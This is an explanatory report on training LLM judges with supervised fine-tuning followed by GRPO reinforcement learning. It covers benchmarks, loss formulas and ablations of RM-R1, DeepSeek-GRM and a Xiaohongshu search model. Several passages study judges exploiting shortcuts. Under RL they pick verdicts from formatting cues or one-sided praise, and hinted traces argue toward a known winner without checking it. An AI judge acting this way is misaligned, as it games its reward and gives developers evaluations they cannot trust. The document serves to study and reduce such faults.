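# Supervised training and reinforcement learning in sequence when building LLM judges

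## What an LLM judge is and how supervised and reinforcement training change it

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates text written by other language models. It reads a prompt and one or more responses, then either scores a response or picks the better of several. LLM judges became common because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because hurried raters make mistakes on long technical answers. Some judges are general-purpose models given a suitable prompt. Others are trained specifically to judge, often in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce judgments written by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own judgments, and training makes those that receive higher rewards more likely.

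### One judgment from start to finish

*RM-R1*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Li and colleagues about a family of judges of the same name, gives a short example. The prompt is "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Response A only lists eleven symptoms, including anaemia, jaundice, vision loss and painful skin lesions. Response B explains that the disease is a genetic disorder of the red blood cells, describes seven symptoms in a sentence or two each, and suggests seeing a healthcare provider.

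The judge starts by classifying the prompt as chat rather than reasoning. It then writes a rubric for this question that weights accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. Accuracy gets the most weight because the question is medical. Next, the judge compares the two responses on each criterion. The comparison includes an objection that skin lesions and vision loss are not typical of the disease. The output ends with a verdict for B, and everything before that verdict is the reasoning trace.

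Chen and colleagues count this verdict as correct. But the judge generated the medical claims in the trace itself, and at least one is doubtful, since vision loss is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease. The usual RL reward for a correct verdict is the same whether or not the reasoning behind it includes a doubtful step.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes several uses for judges. They rank models on benchmarks, select the best of several candidate answers before a user sees any of them, and supply the reward when a developer trains another model with RL. A judge that supplies the reward is called a generative reward model. The older alternative is a scalar reward model, a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single number and no text.

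### Scoring one response or choosing between two

A pointwise judge scores each response separately. DeepSeek-GRM, the judge that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10. A pairwise judge reads two responses together and picks the better one, as in the sickle-cell example.

Pairwise judges often have position bias, meaning that their verdict changes when the two responses are swapped. A pointwise judge scores each response separately, so order can't affect its scores. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore call pointwise judges consistent by design. Pairwise judging also takes more computation when there are many candidates, since 32 responses need only 32 pointwise scores but form 496 pairs. However, a pointwise judge with only ten possible scores will often produce ties.

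### What the benchmarks measure

Four benchmarks turn up again and again in work on trained judges, and their percentages do not all mean the same thing.

RewardBench, from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), has 2,985 prompts covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response, and the score is the share of prompts on which the judge favours the chosen one, so guessing gives 50%. Several models now score above 90%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that scores were about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor.

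*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge detects a small error when style favors the wrong answer. In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave a correct explanation 4.48 and a copy with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" 4.47. It gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66. Each prompt in the benchmark has three correct and three wrong responses, one of each in a concise style, a detailed plain style and a detailed style with formatting. Comparing each correct response with each wrong one gives nine comparisons. "Hard" accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the comparisons where the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

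Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) is meant to predict how good a model will be after training against a given reward model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) combined 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, with a set of responses whose correctness a program can check.

JudgeBench consists of 350 pairs of responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, one objectively right and the other wrong. The judge sees every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as an error. A judge that guesses at random therefore scores about 25%, compared with 50% on RewardBench, and a judge that always picks the first response scores zero. *AdaJudge* (2026) still uses both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Some papers add RMB, which Chen and colleagues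 describe as covering 49 real-world scenarios of helpfulness and harmlessness, with pairwise comparisons and choices among several responses.

### Supervised fine-tuning: copying a written judgment

For SFT a developer needs finished judgments to copy. Let *x* be the judge's input, which is the prompt plus the responses, and let *y* be a written judgment, which is a reasoning trace followed by a verdict. The model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*. The loss is

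$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π_θ is the model with weights θ, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before position *t*. At each position in a written judgment, the loss penalises the model for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is about 0.11 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1.

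Every token carries the same weight in this sum. If the trace runs to 500 tokens and the verdict to a handful, training mostly teaches the model to imitate how the judgment is written and does little to make the verdict correct. The result therefore depends heavily on who wrote the judgments. When a stronger model wrote them, the procedure is called distillation. Developers commonly add rejection sampling, in which they generate several judgments and keep only those whose verdict matches a known label.

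### How a labelled pair becomes a reward

RL needs a reward for each judgment the model writes. In mathematics, a program can easily compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the answer key. Most chat prompts have no answer key, but a recorded label of which of two responses is better can serve as one. The judge writes its trace and verdict, and a program extracts the verdict and compares it with the label. Chen and colleagues give +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, so the judgment for B in the sickle-cell case earns +1. They also print a judgment of the same pair by a judge trained with RL alone. That judge gave the most weight to relevance and chose A, which would earn −1.

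The labels can also be generated without human annotators. Whitehouse and colleagues built 22,000 synthetic training pairs. For 17,000 everyday user prompts, they had a model write a distorted version of the instruction and answer that instead, so the response was worse by construction. For 5,000 mathematics problems, they used sampled solutions with a wrong final answer as the rejected responses.

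The program checks whether the judge agrees with the label. Labels can be wrong, and a judge trained on noisy labels also learns the noise. Lambert and colleagues note that on some older human preference datasets, disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to 60–70%.

### GRPO, with eight rollouts

The usual RL method for judges is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier practice relied on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second model, typically of similar size, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without the second model. It samples a group of complete outputs, or rollouts, for the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. The advantage of rollout *i* is

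$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *r*ᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training raises the probability of the tokens in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative.

Suppose a judge produces eight judgments of one pair and six have the right verdict. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each right judgment gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ −1.73. The six small pushes up and two large pushes down sum to zero. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because the division cancels the scale.

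| Right verdicts out of 8 | Advantage of a right judgment | Advantage of a wrong judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The last row matters in practice because when all eight judgments are right, or all eight are wrong, none differs from the average and the judge learns nothing from the pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly every output is right or nearly every output is wrong. The division doubles each judgment's distance from the mean when four of the eight are right, and triples it when seven are.

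Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if the final verdict is right, training reinforces a sensible rubric and an irrelevant aside equally. Training can separate the two only over many rollouts, and only to the extent that sensible rubrics lead to right verdicts more often. GRPO also clips each update, so moving a token's probability beyond a set distance in the favoured direction doesn't improve the objective any further.

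### The KL penalty

Reward alone puts no limit on how strange a judge's text may become, so most recipes subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

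where π_ref and π_θ are the probabilities that the reference model and the model in training give to that token. If they agree, the expression is zero. If the model in training now gives the token half its old probability, the expression is 2 − 0.69 − 1, or about 0.31. A coefficient β then sets how much this counts against the reward. The reference is normally the model as it stood just before RL, so a judge that has been through SFT stays tied to its SFT habits.

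Recipes differ widely on β. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which trained a reasoning model, used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty constrained training much less. *AgentMath* (2025) leaves the penalty out to encourage exploration. Liu, Wang and colleagues instead raised β for DeepSeek-GRM, partly to keep the judge's output in the required format.

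### Copying against reweighting

*DeepSeekMath* writes SFT and GRPO in the same form, as a change in the probability of some text multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1, so the model learns to copy the tokens it is given. In GRPO, the model generates the text itself and the coefficient depends on the reward, so training reweights what the model already produces.

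Because of this difference, SFT can teach a judge a way of working that it would almost never have found by itself, such as writing a weighted rubric before reading closely. SFT also teaches the judge to copy the teacher's mistakes. RL can only strengthen kinds of traces that appear among the judge's samples. A pairwise judge's samples will always include correct verdicts, since a guess is right half the time. They may not include good reasoning, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful comparison.

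Reweighting can still have a large effect, because each update changes what the model samples next and these changes can add up over thousands of updates. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by RL with no SFT, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

### From prompted judges to RL judges

The first LLM judges were general-purpose models prompted to judge. In 2023 *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Judges with supervised training appeared in the same year, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists PandaLM, JudgeLM, Prometheus and Auto-J among them. Their developers trained them on crowdsourced preferences or on judgments by GPT-4, and Tan and colleagues report that such judges often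 do poorly on unfamiliar tasks. Developers then turned to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to widen the gap in probability between a better and a worse text. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first and then DPO on pairs of right and wrong judgments sampled from the resulting model. *DeepSeek-R1* appeared in January 2025, and within months DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1 had applied the reinforcement learning method GRPO to judging. Later work has used more complex rewards. *JudgePanel* (2026), for example, trains a compact judge on several rewards at once and adjusts their weights during training.

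### Two meanings of "cold start"

The literature uses "cold start" in two opposite senses. In *DeepSeek-R1*, "cold-start data" means the few thousand supervised examples on which the model trains before RL. DeepSeek-GRM's supervised stage is also called a "cold start", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "Cold-Start Supervised Fine-Tuning". But in *RM-R1*, "Cold Start RL" means RL without a supervised stage, and "Warm Start RL" means RL after distillation. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise calls DeepSeek-R1-Zero's omission of SFT a "cold-start approach".

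*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) uses "cold start phase" for the unstable early period of RL, which the supervised examples were meant to fix. The confusion seems to have arisen when people began using the same term for the supervised training itself.

This report calls any supervised stage before RL a warm start, even where a paper uses another name. RL-only training applies RL to an existing instruction-tuned or reasoning model without first training it on judgments, though the model has usually had plenty of supervised training on other tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is also called RL-only, but it started from a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so its success is weaker evidence about RL-only judges than the shared label suggests.

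## Why the supervised stage usually comes first

Developers already ran SFT before RL when they trained models on human feedback, and the DeepSeek team kept that order for its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. RL alone had produced strong reasoning, but training was slow, and the output was badly structured and mixed languages (Hu, Gu et al., *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). Adding a supervised stage before RL fixed these problems, and most reasoning models since have followed the same order.

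People who build LLM judges have adopted the practice of supervised training before reinforcement learning for four main reasons. A supervised stage makes verdicts readable by a program, keeps reasoning traces at a stable length, teaches criteria the model would not find by itself, and gives the KL penalty a better reference model. Some of these reasons are much weaker for judging than for mathematics.

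### Verdicts that a program can read

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) applied RL directly to a base model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, on a card game in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. Every run failed to improve because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the reward program could extract neither an answer nor a reward. RL worked when the model had been through SFT first.

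A short calculation gives the cost of unreadable output. Suppose a judge writes *G* judgments of one pair, and each has a chance *p* of containing a verdict that is both readable and right. Such a judgment earns 1, and anything else earns 0. The chance that all *G* earn the reward is *p*ᴳ, and the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)ᴳ. In both cases the judge learns nothing, so the chance that the group carries a learning signal is

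$$P(\text{signal}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts this gives:

| Situation | *p* | All eight earn the reward | None does | Chance of a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of outputs are readable, half of those right | 0.025 | about 0% | 82% | 18% |
| Every output is readable, the judge guesses | 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| The judge is nearly always right on this pair | 0.9 | 43% | about 0% | 57% |

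In the first row, the developer generates eight rollouts for each pair, but more than four pairs in five give no training signal. Training can still recover, because readable verdicts get a higher average reward than unreadable ones, so RL will slowly make them more common. But if only one output in a thousand were readable, the chance of a signal from each pair would be 0.4%, and learning would practically stop.

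Few builders start from a model whose verdicts are mostly unreadable. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, prompted Qwen3-14B to judge without training it for the task, and it agreed with the human preference on 74.1% of pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset, so at least that share of its verdicts must have been readable. Format also takes few examples to teach. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning, which suggests that they mainly taught it a format. The need for readable verdicts therefore justifies a brief supervised stage for a base model, and hardly any for an instruction-tuned one.

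A warm start can also make a signal less likely, as the last row of the table shows. If it lifts *p* on a pair from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of a signal drops from 99% to 57%. The formula has to be applied pair by pair, because applying it to average accuracy can overestimate the chance of a signal. A judge that is right 75% of the time on every pair gets a signal from 90% of its groups, while a judge with the same average accuracy that is always right on half the pairs and guesses on the rest gets a signal from only 50%.

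### A coin flip earns half the rewards

The standard argument for a warm start is that SFT makes a model good enough to find rewards through exploration, but this argument is weak for a pairwise judge, which can earn the reward half the time by guessing. It is stronger for competition mathematics. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right once in a thousand tries, and eight guesses include a correct one less than 1% of the time. A model that can't do the mathematics will therefore hardly ever receive a reward.

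But the formula only counts groups with unequal rewards, and unequal rewards aren't always informative. If a judge writes a trace and then picks a response at random, training reinforces the lucky traces and discourages the unlucky ones, whatever they contain. Over many pairs, these updates roughly cancel. Shortcuts that do better than chance are a more serious problem, because RL reinforces them consistently.

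A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, which Lai and colleagues call spurious correctness. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and offers advice in a bulleted list, while the other is clinical and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly prefers the first, but because of the bullets. Lai and colleagues measure spurious correctness as the share of right verdicts whose reasons miss the point of a reference judgment. When they trained Qwen3-14B with RL on verdicts alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. On the same data, the smaller Qwen3-8B's spurious correctness went from 45.8% to 44.6%, so this training doesn't always increase it.

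Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They split the reasons that human annotators had written into separate points and measured the share that a judge's own reasons matched. RL on verdicts alone lowered this share from 25.1% to 21.1%, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. Careful checking takes many tokens and adds little reward when cues that need fewer tokens lead to the same verdict, so training gradually shifts the judge towards those cues.

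For judges, the case for SFT rests more on the content of their reasoning than on helping RL find rewards. Training on a good teacher's traces might teach a judge to reason soundly before RL starts rewarding its verdicts. The evidence that this works is suggestive at best. Lai and colleagues tested two 32B versions of RM-R1 on HelpSteer3. Spurious correctness was 32.9% for the version trained on written judgments before RL and 50.7% for the version that went straight from a general reasoning model to RL. However, the two versions started from different models, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference judgments and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them. RM-R1's warm start included traces from another frontier model, which may resemble Gemini's reasoning in ways that have little to do with soundness.

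Changing the reward is another remedy besides SFT. Wang and colleagues made it depend on the reasons as well as the verdict, and one-sided praise fell to 0.05%. This approach needs written reasons to compare against, so the builder still has the expense of collecting them.

### Traces of a stable length

A trace that exceeds the output limit is cut off before the verdict, so overlong traces lower *p*, as bad formatting does. Chen and colleagues saw the reward of an RL-only judge fall sharply late in training as its traces grew longer, while a warm-started judge trained more smoothly.

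SFT alone doesn't settle response length, though. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long mathematics solutions. The model's responses got much longer at first and shortened only with further training, and the longest responses tended to come with the worst scores. Weaker models tended to pick up the verbosity of the examples without the gains in reasoning. The models were writing solutions rather than judgments, but if judges behave the same way, a builder who stops SFT early may begin RL when the judge's responses are at their longest.

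### Criteria the model would not find: Xiaohongshu's search model

Some criteria are specific to one organisation, and Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* that a model can't reliably discover such rules by unguided exploration. They trained a model to apply the rules that Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, has developed over years for how well a user's post answers a search query. The model works like a pointwise judge, except that it grades people's posts instead of the output of language models. It uses five labels, from −1 (strongly irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Under one of the rules, if a query compares several things, a post with details about only one of them can score at most 1.

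Zeng and colleagues put the rules in the prompt, which asks the model to work in three steps. It first compares the query and the post in general terms, then checks whether any special rule caps the score, and finally weighs both results, giving a score at the end of each step. When the team applied RL directly in preliminary experiments, the reasoning was unstable and the model often failed to follow the three steps. They give no figures for these runs. The starting model was an in-house version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, not a raw base model.

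The team therefore had DeepSeek-R1 write traces with the same three-step prompt. Twenty-five trained annotators had labelled a million query-post pairs over three months, and the team kept a trace only if its final score matched the human label. This filter mattered because DeepSeek-R1 chose the right label on a test set only 49.3% of the time even with the rules in its prompt, and 41.5% without them. Filtering also changed the mix of labels, so the team resampled to restore it. That left 500,000 traces, of which 150,000 served as the warm start for RL.

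| Training | Accuracy, random queries | Accuracy, rare queries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 200,000 labels without reasoning | 78.6% | 77.7% |
| SFT on 150,000 traces | 59.4% | 59.2% |
| SFT on 500,000 traces | 63.1% | 63.6% |
| SFT on 150,000 traces, then GRPO on 50,000 examples | 80.9% | 77.0% |
| The same, with credit for each step | 81.2% | 77.7% |

The warm start alone produced a poor judge, about 19 points worse than a model trained to output only the label. RL then added more than 21 points on random queries. The traces seem to have taught the model a procedure, which it applied badly until RL improved it. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only with RL, so it can't show how much of the final accuracy depended on the warm start.

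The method in the last row uses the intermediate scores to avoid rewarding bad reasoning that reaches the right verdict. Training reinforces only the steps with correct scores when the final label is right, and penalises only the steps with incorrect scores when the label is wrong. The gain over ordinary GRPO is only 0.3 points on random queries and 0.7 on rare ones.

Zeng and colleagues also had to deal with the loss of training signal after a warm start. Before RL, they sampled 64 judgments of each example and dropped the examples that the model judged correctly more than 97% of the time. At *p* = 0.97, a group of eight judgments has only a 22% chance of providing a training signal. They also dropped examples on which the model almost never got even the distinction between relevant and irrelevant right, because many of these had wrong labels or posts with too little content.

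### A better reference for the KL penalty

Without a warm start, the reference model for the KL penalty is a general-purpose model. Suppose this model seldom writes weighted rubrics, but all eight judgments of a pair open with one. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the reward has almost no net effect on their shared opening, while the penalty pulls all eight back towards the reference model. After a warm start, the reference model also writes rubrics, so this pull disappears.

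How much this matters depends on the penalty coefficient β. Zeng and colleagues set it to 0.001, which pulls the judge only weakly toward the reference model, and without a penalty, a better reference model provides no benefit. A prompt can also provide part of the benefit, because the reference model receives the same prompt as the judge. If that prompt includes an instruction to write a rubric, both models are likely to write one.

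There is also no clean test that separates the benefit of a better reference from that of a better starting point. Chen and colleagues use the checkpoint before RL as the reference in both their RL-only and their warm-started runs, so the reference and the starting point change together.

### Does SFT only memorise?

The best-known argument against relying on SFT is "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes", by Chu and colleagues. In their card game, jacks, queens and kings were worth 10 in training but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In their navigation task, directions were given as compass points in training but as "left" and "right" in the test. Further RL raised success in the card game under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, and accuracy per step in navigation from 80.8% to 91.8%. Further SFT cut them to 3.4% and 1.3%. Chen and colleagues cite this paper as a reason for following distillation with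 RL.

However, both arms of the experiment started from the same supervised checkpoint, so the result favours SFT followed by RL over SFT alone but gives little support to RL-only training. Chu and colleagues also found that RL could not rescue a checkpoint after too much SFT.

Later work attributes the failure more to the experiments than to the method. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and traced it to training prompts that never varied. They trained models on a box-pushing puzzle with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time the prompt asked for numbers, but the program still accepted only the old words. The models succeeded about as often as in training, so they could still solve the puzzle but had learned to ignore the instructions. Using random words for the four moves in each training example largely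 fixed this. When the training examples also included worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat RL, even on harder puzzles.

Ren and colleagues point to short training as a reason for weak results outside the training subject. After one pass through their mathematics data, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved little on some other subjects and had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. The same training made the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

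Hou, Zhang and colleagues (*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, 2026) object that the usual comparison gives SFT far less data. RL trains on eight rollouts per prompt, while SFT typically trains on one correct answer. When they gave SFT as many rollouts as RL (about 138,000, of which about 98,000 had wrong answers), it generalised about as well. It did better than RL when 90% of the rollouts came from a model already trained with RL and 10% from Qwen3-14B.

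That mixture points to a limit on these rebuttals. Lin and colleagues also took their worked reasoning from a model they had first trained with RL on the same tasks. SFT can evidently teach a model what RL has found, but only after someone has run RL.

The kind of supervised data may also matter. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on synthetic tasks in which RL generalised after SFT on separate basic skills, but not after SFT on complete traces. The warm starts for RM-R1 and the Xiaohongshu model both used complete traces. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* also reports that SFT helps later RL mainly when the base model is weak, and can do harm when it is strong.

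None of the experiments in this debate trained a judge. One observation from the Xiaohongshu model is more relevant to judges, and it doesn't fit the slogan. When the team changed the rules in the prompt after RL, the model tended to keep reasoning by the old ones. Zeng and colleagues suspect the cause was that the rules stayed fixed throughout RL, which is much the same fault that Lin and colleagues found in SFT. A builder who expects the criteria to change should probably vary them in both stages.

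## How much accuracy each stage adds

To measure what a training stage contributes, researchers usually run an ablation, in which they train the same judge without that stage and compare the scores. Chen and colleagues did this for RM-R1, and Liu and colleagues did it for DeepSeek-GRM. In both cases, either stage alone produced most of the improvement, and adding the other raised the score by about 0.5 to 2.5 points.

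### RM-R1: a small gain from the warm start

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-Instruct-32B on about 72,000 labelled pairs covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. Before training, they removed a source that made up about 30% of their largest dataset. Its rejected responses all contained a special token that the accepted ones lacked, so a judge could have learned to detect the token instead of evaluating the answers.

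About 8,700 of the pairs went to the warm start and 64,000 to GRPO, with seven rollouts per pair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the traces for the warm start. About a quarter of them were wrong, mostly on harder chat prompts, so OpenAI's o3 rewrote those after seeing both the faulty trace and the correct answer. The resulting RewardBench scores were:

| Training | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
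|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| RL-only, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| RL-only, prompt asks for a rubric | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| RL-only, full prompt | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Warm start, then RL, full prompt | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

The full prompt has the judge follow the steps in the sickle-cell example, except on reasoning tasks, where the judge solves the problem itself instead of writing a rubric. RL with a plain prompt added 3.7 points, switching to the full prompt added another 1.3, and a warm start by distillation before RL added 0.6. Chen and colleagues write that distillation improves performance "across all axes", but the reasoning score fell from 96.3 to 95.2.

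Nearly all of the warm start's gain came from the easy chat category, which rose by 3.0 points, or only about eleven of its 358 prompts. The other three categories changed by +0.5, +0.3 and −1.1, an average slightly below zero. The untrained model had already scored 95.8 on chat, so the warm start mainly prevented a loss that RL would otherwise have caused.

RewardBench has too few prompts to measure a gain of this size reliably. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* prompts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for the final judge's chat score is √(0.953 × 0.047 / 358), or 1.1 points. For the average of the four categories, it is about 0.6 points, as large as the gain itself. Chen and colleagues give one score per row, so any variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

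The runs also differed in their rewards. The RL-only judges received an extra point for correct formatting, while the warm-started judge was rewarded only for its verdict. This probably made little difference, because if every rollout in a group has the right format, they all receive the extra point, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's mean reward.

A more serious problem is that Chen and colleagues tested the warm start's own contribution only on RewardBench. Their other comparisons, also with the 32B model, cover three benchmarks:

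| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on verdicts without reasoning, all data | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Distillation only, about 9,000 examples | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Distillation, then RL | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

A judge that writes no reasoning came within 0.5 points of RM-R1 on RewardBench but fell 7.1 points behind on RMB. Because RewardBench scores differ so little with and without reasoning, they are a poor measure of better reasoning, and the warm start's 0.6-point gain there may well understate its effect on other benchmarks. RL after distillation added an average of 2.0 points across the three benchmarks.

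A rougher comparison covers all three benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also applied RL directly to Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples of general reasoning, with no warm start on judgments. At 32B, this judge averaged 81.5, against 81.2 for the warm-started one. It scored higher at 14B (79.6 against 77.8) but lower at 7B (69.2 against 73.9). The 32B version was much better at judging mathematics on RM-Bench (91.8 against 80.2) and worse on RMB (69.8 against 73.0). Because the starting models differ, these results can't isolate the effect of the warm start, but they suggest that general reasoning training can replace it in larger models.

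The warm start may do more for stability than for accuracy. The RL-only run whose reward fell late in training used Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, and Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to possible overfitting. They don't report a benchmark score for that judge, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. The warm-started model began with longer traces, shortened them, and lengthened them again later. A builder who saves checkpoints regularly can go back to one from before the fall and lose only some compute.

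### DeepSeek-GRM: two stages with overlapping gains

Liu and colleagues started from Gemma-2-27B, a pretrained model. Their supervised stage combined 1.07 million general instruction examples with 186,000 written judgments, and the RL stage used 237,000 examples. For each prompt, the judge writes principles, then a critique, then a score for each response. During RL, the reward is +1 if the best response gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. The scores below are averages over RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE.

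| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| No judgments in the supervised stage | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| Judgments in the supervised stage | 68.8 | 69.9 |

Supervised training on judgments added 2.7 points by itself, and RL by itself added 2.6. Together they added 3.8 points, compared with the 5.3 expected if the gains were independent. The gains therefore overlap by 1.5 points, which either stage could supply. Adding RL to supervised training contributed 1.1 points, and adding supervised training to RL contributed 1.2.

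RM-R1 shows the same overlap on RewardBench. Distillation alone added 3.2 points and RL with the full prompt added 5.0, but together they added only 5.6, less than the 8.2 points their separate gains sum to.

The judge with neither stage had still trained on the general instruction data. Removing that data from the supervised stage lowered the score from 68.8 to 63.3, about twice the loss from removing the judgments. Other choices also had larger effects than a second stage. Without the written principles, the full judge's score fell from 69.9 to 67.5. Without the preference pairs from MATH, a dataset of competition math problems, its RewardBench score fell from 86.0 to 83.0, mostly on harder chat prompts.

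How much RL adds also depends on how the judgments are generated and how many are combined. The 1.1-point gain comes from greedy decoding, in which the judge always writes its most probable next token. When Liu and colleagues sampled a single judgment at temperature 0.5, which adds some randomness, RL raised the score only from 67.8 to 67.9. When they sampled eight judgments and added up the scores, RL raised it from 69.3 to 70.6. A builder who plans to sample one judgment per response may gain almost no accuracy from RL unless they switch to greedy decoding.

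The ablation also didn't match compute. On 128 A100 GPUs, the supervised stage took 19.2 hours (about 2,460 GPU-hours) and RL took 15.6 hours (about 2,000 GPU-hours). The judge trained with both stages used both budgets, and the table has no RL-only judge trained longer to match. Some of the last 1.2 points could simply come from more training.

### Traces written with the answer in view

A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, generated the judgments for DeepSeek-GRM's supervised stage, three for each prompt. Liu and colleagues discarded every judgment that didn't match the label, and dropped the prompt as too easy if all three matched it.

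This filter checks the scores but not the reasoning. A model that guessed between two responses would get one or two of its three judgments right 75% of the time, so bad reasoning can easily pass the filter. The filtering still seems to have helped, because the 27B judge scored 68.8 after the supervised stage alone, while DeepSeek-V2.5 itself scored 67.1 on the same benchmarks.

Some prompts were so hard that the model almost never scored them correctly. Liu and colleagues therefore added hinted sampling, in which the prompt includes the label. They sampled one judgment per prompt this way and discarded it only if it still disagreed with the label.

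Models given a hint sometimes took shortcuts in their judgments, especially on reasoning tasks. With the answer in its prompt, a model can write a critique that leads up to the known winner without checking a proof or tracing through a program. Rejection sampling keeps these critiques because their verdicts are correct. SFT then teaches the judge to write the same kind of critique without a hint, when its conclusion may be wrong.

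| Judgments in the supervised stage | Score without RL |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1 |
| Hinted only | 67.4 |
| Unhinted only | 68.0 |
| Both kinds | 68.8 |

So hinted judgments were useful, though less so than unhinted ones. A quarter of the traces in RM-R1's warm start may have a similar weakness, because o3 saw the correct answer before rewriting them. Chen and colleagues' ablations don't measure the effect of those traces separately.

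RL may repair some of this damage. On RewardBench it raised DeepSeek-GRM's reasoning score from 79.2 to 83.8, while harder chat and safety rose by about one point each and chat fell by 0.6. The judge's traces also lengthened most on reasoning prompts. This pattern is what we would expect if the judge had learned to skip checking and then relearned it, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that explanation directly.

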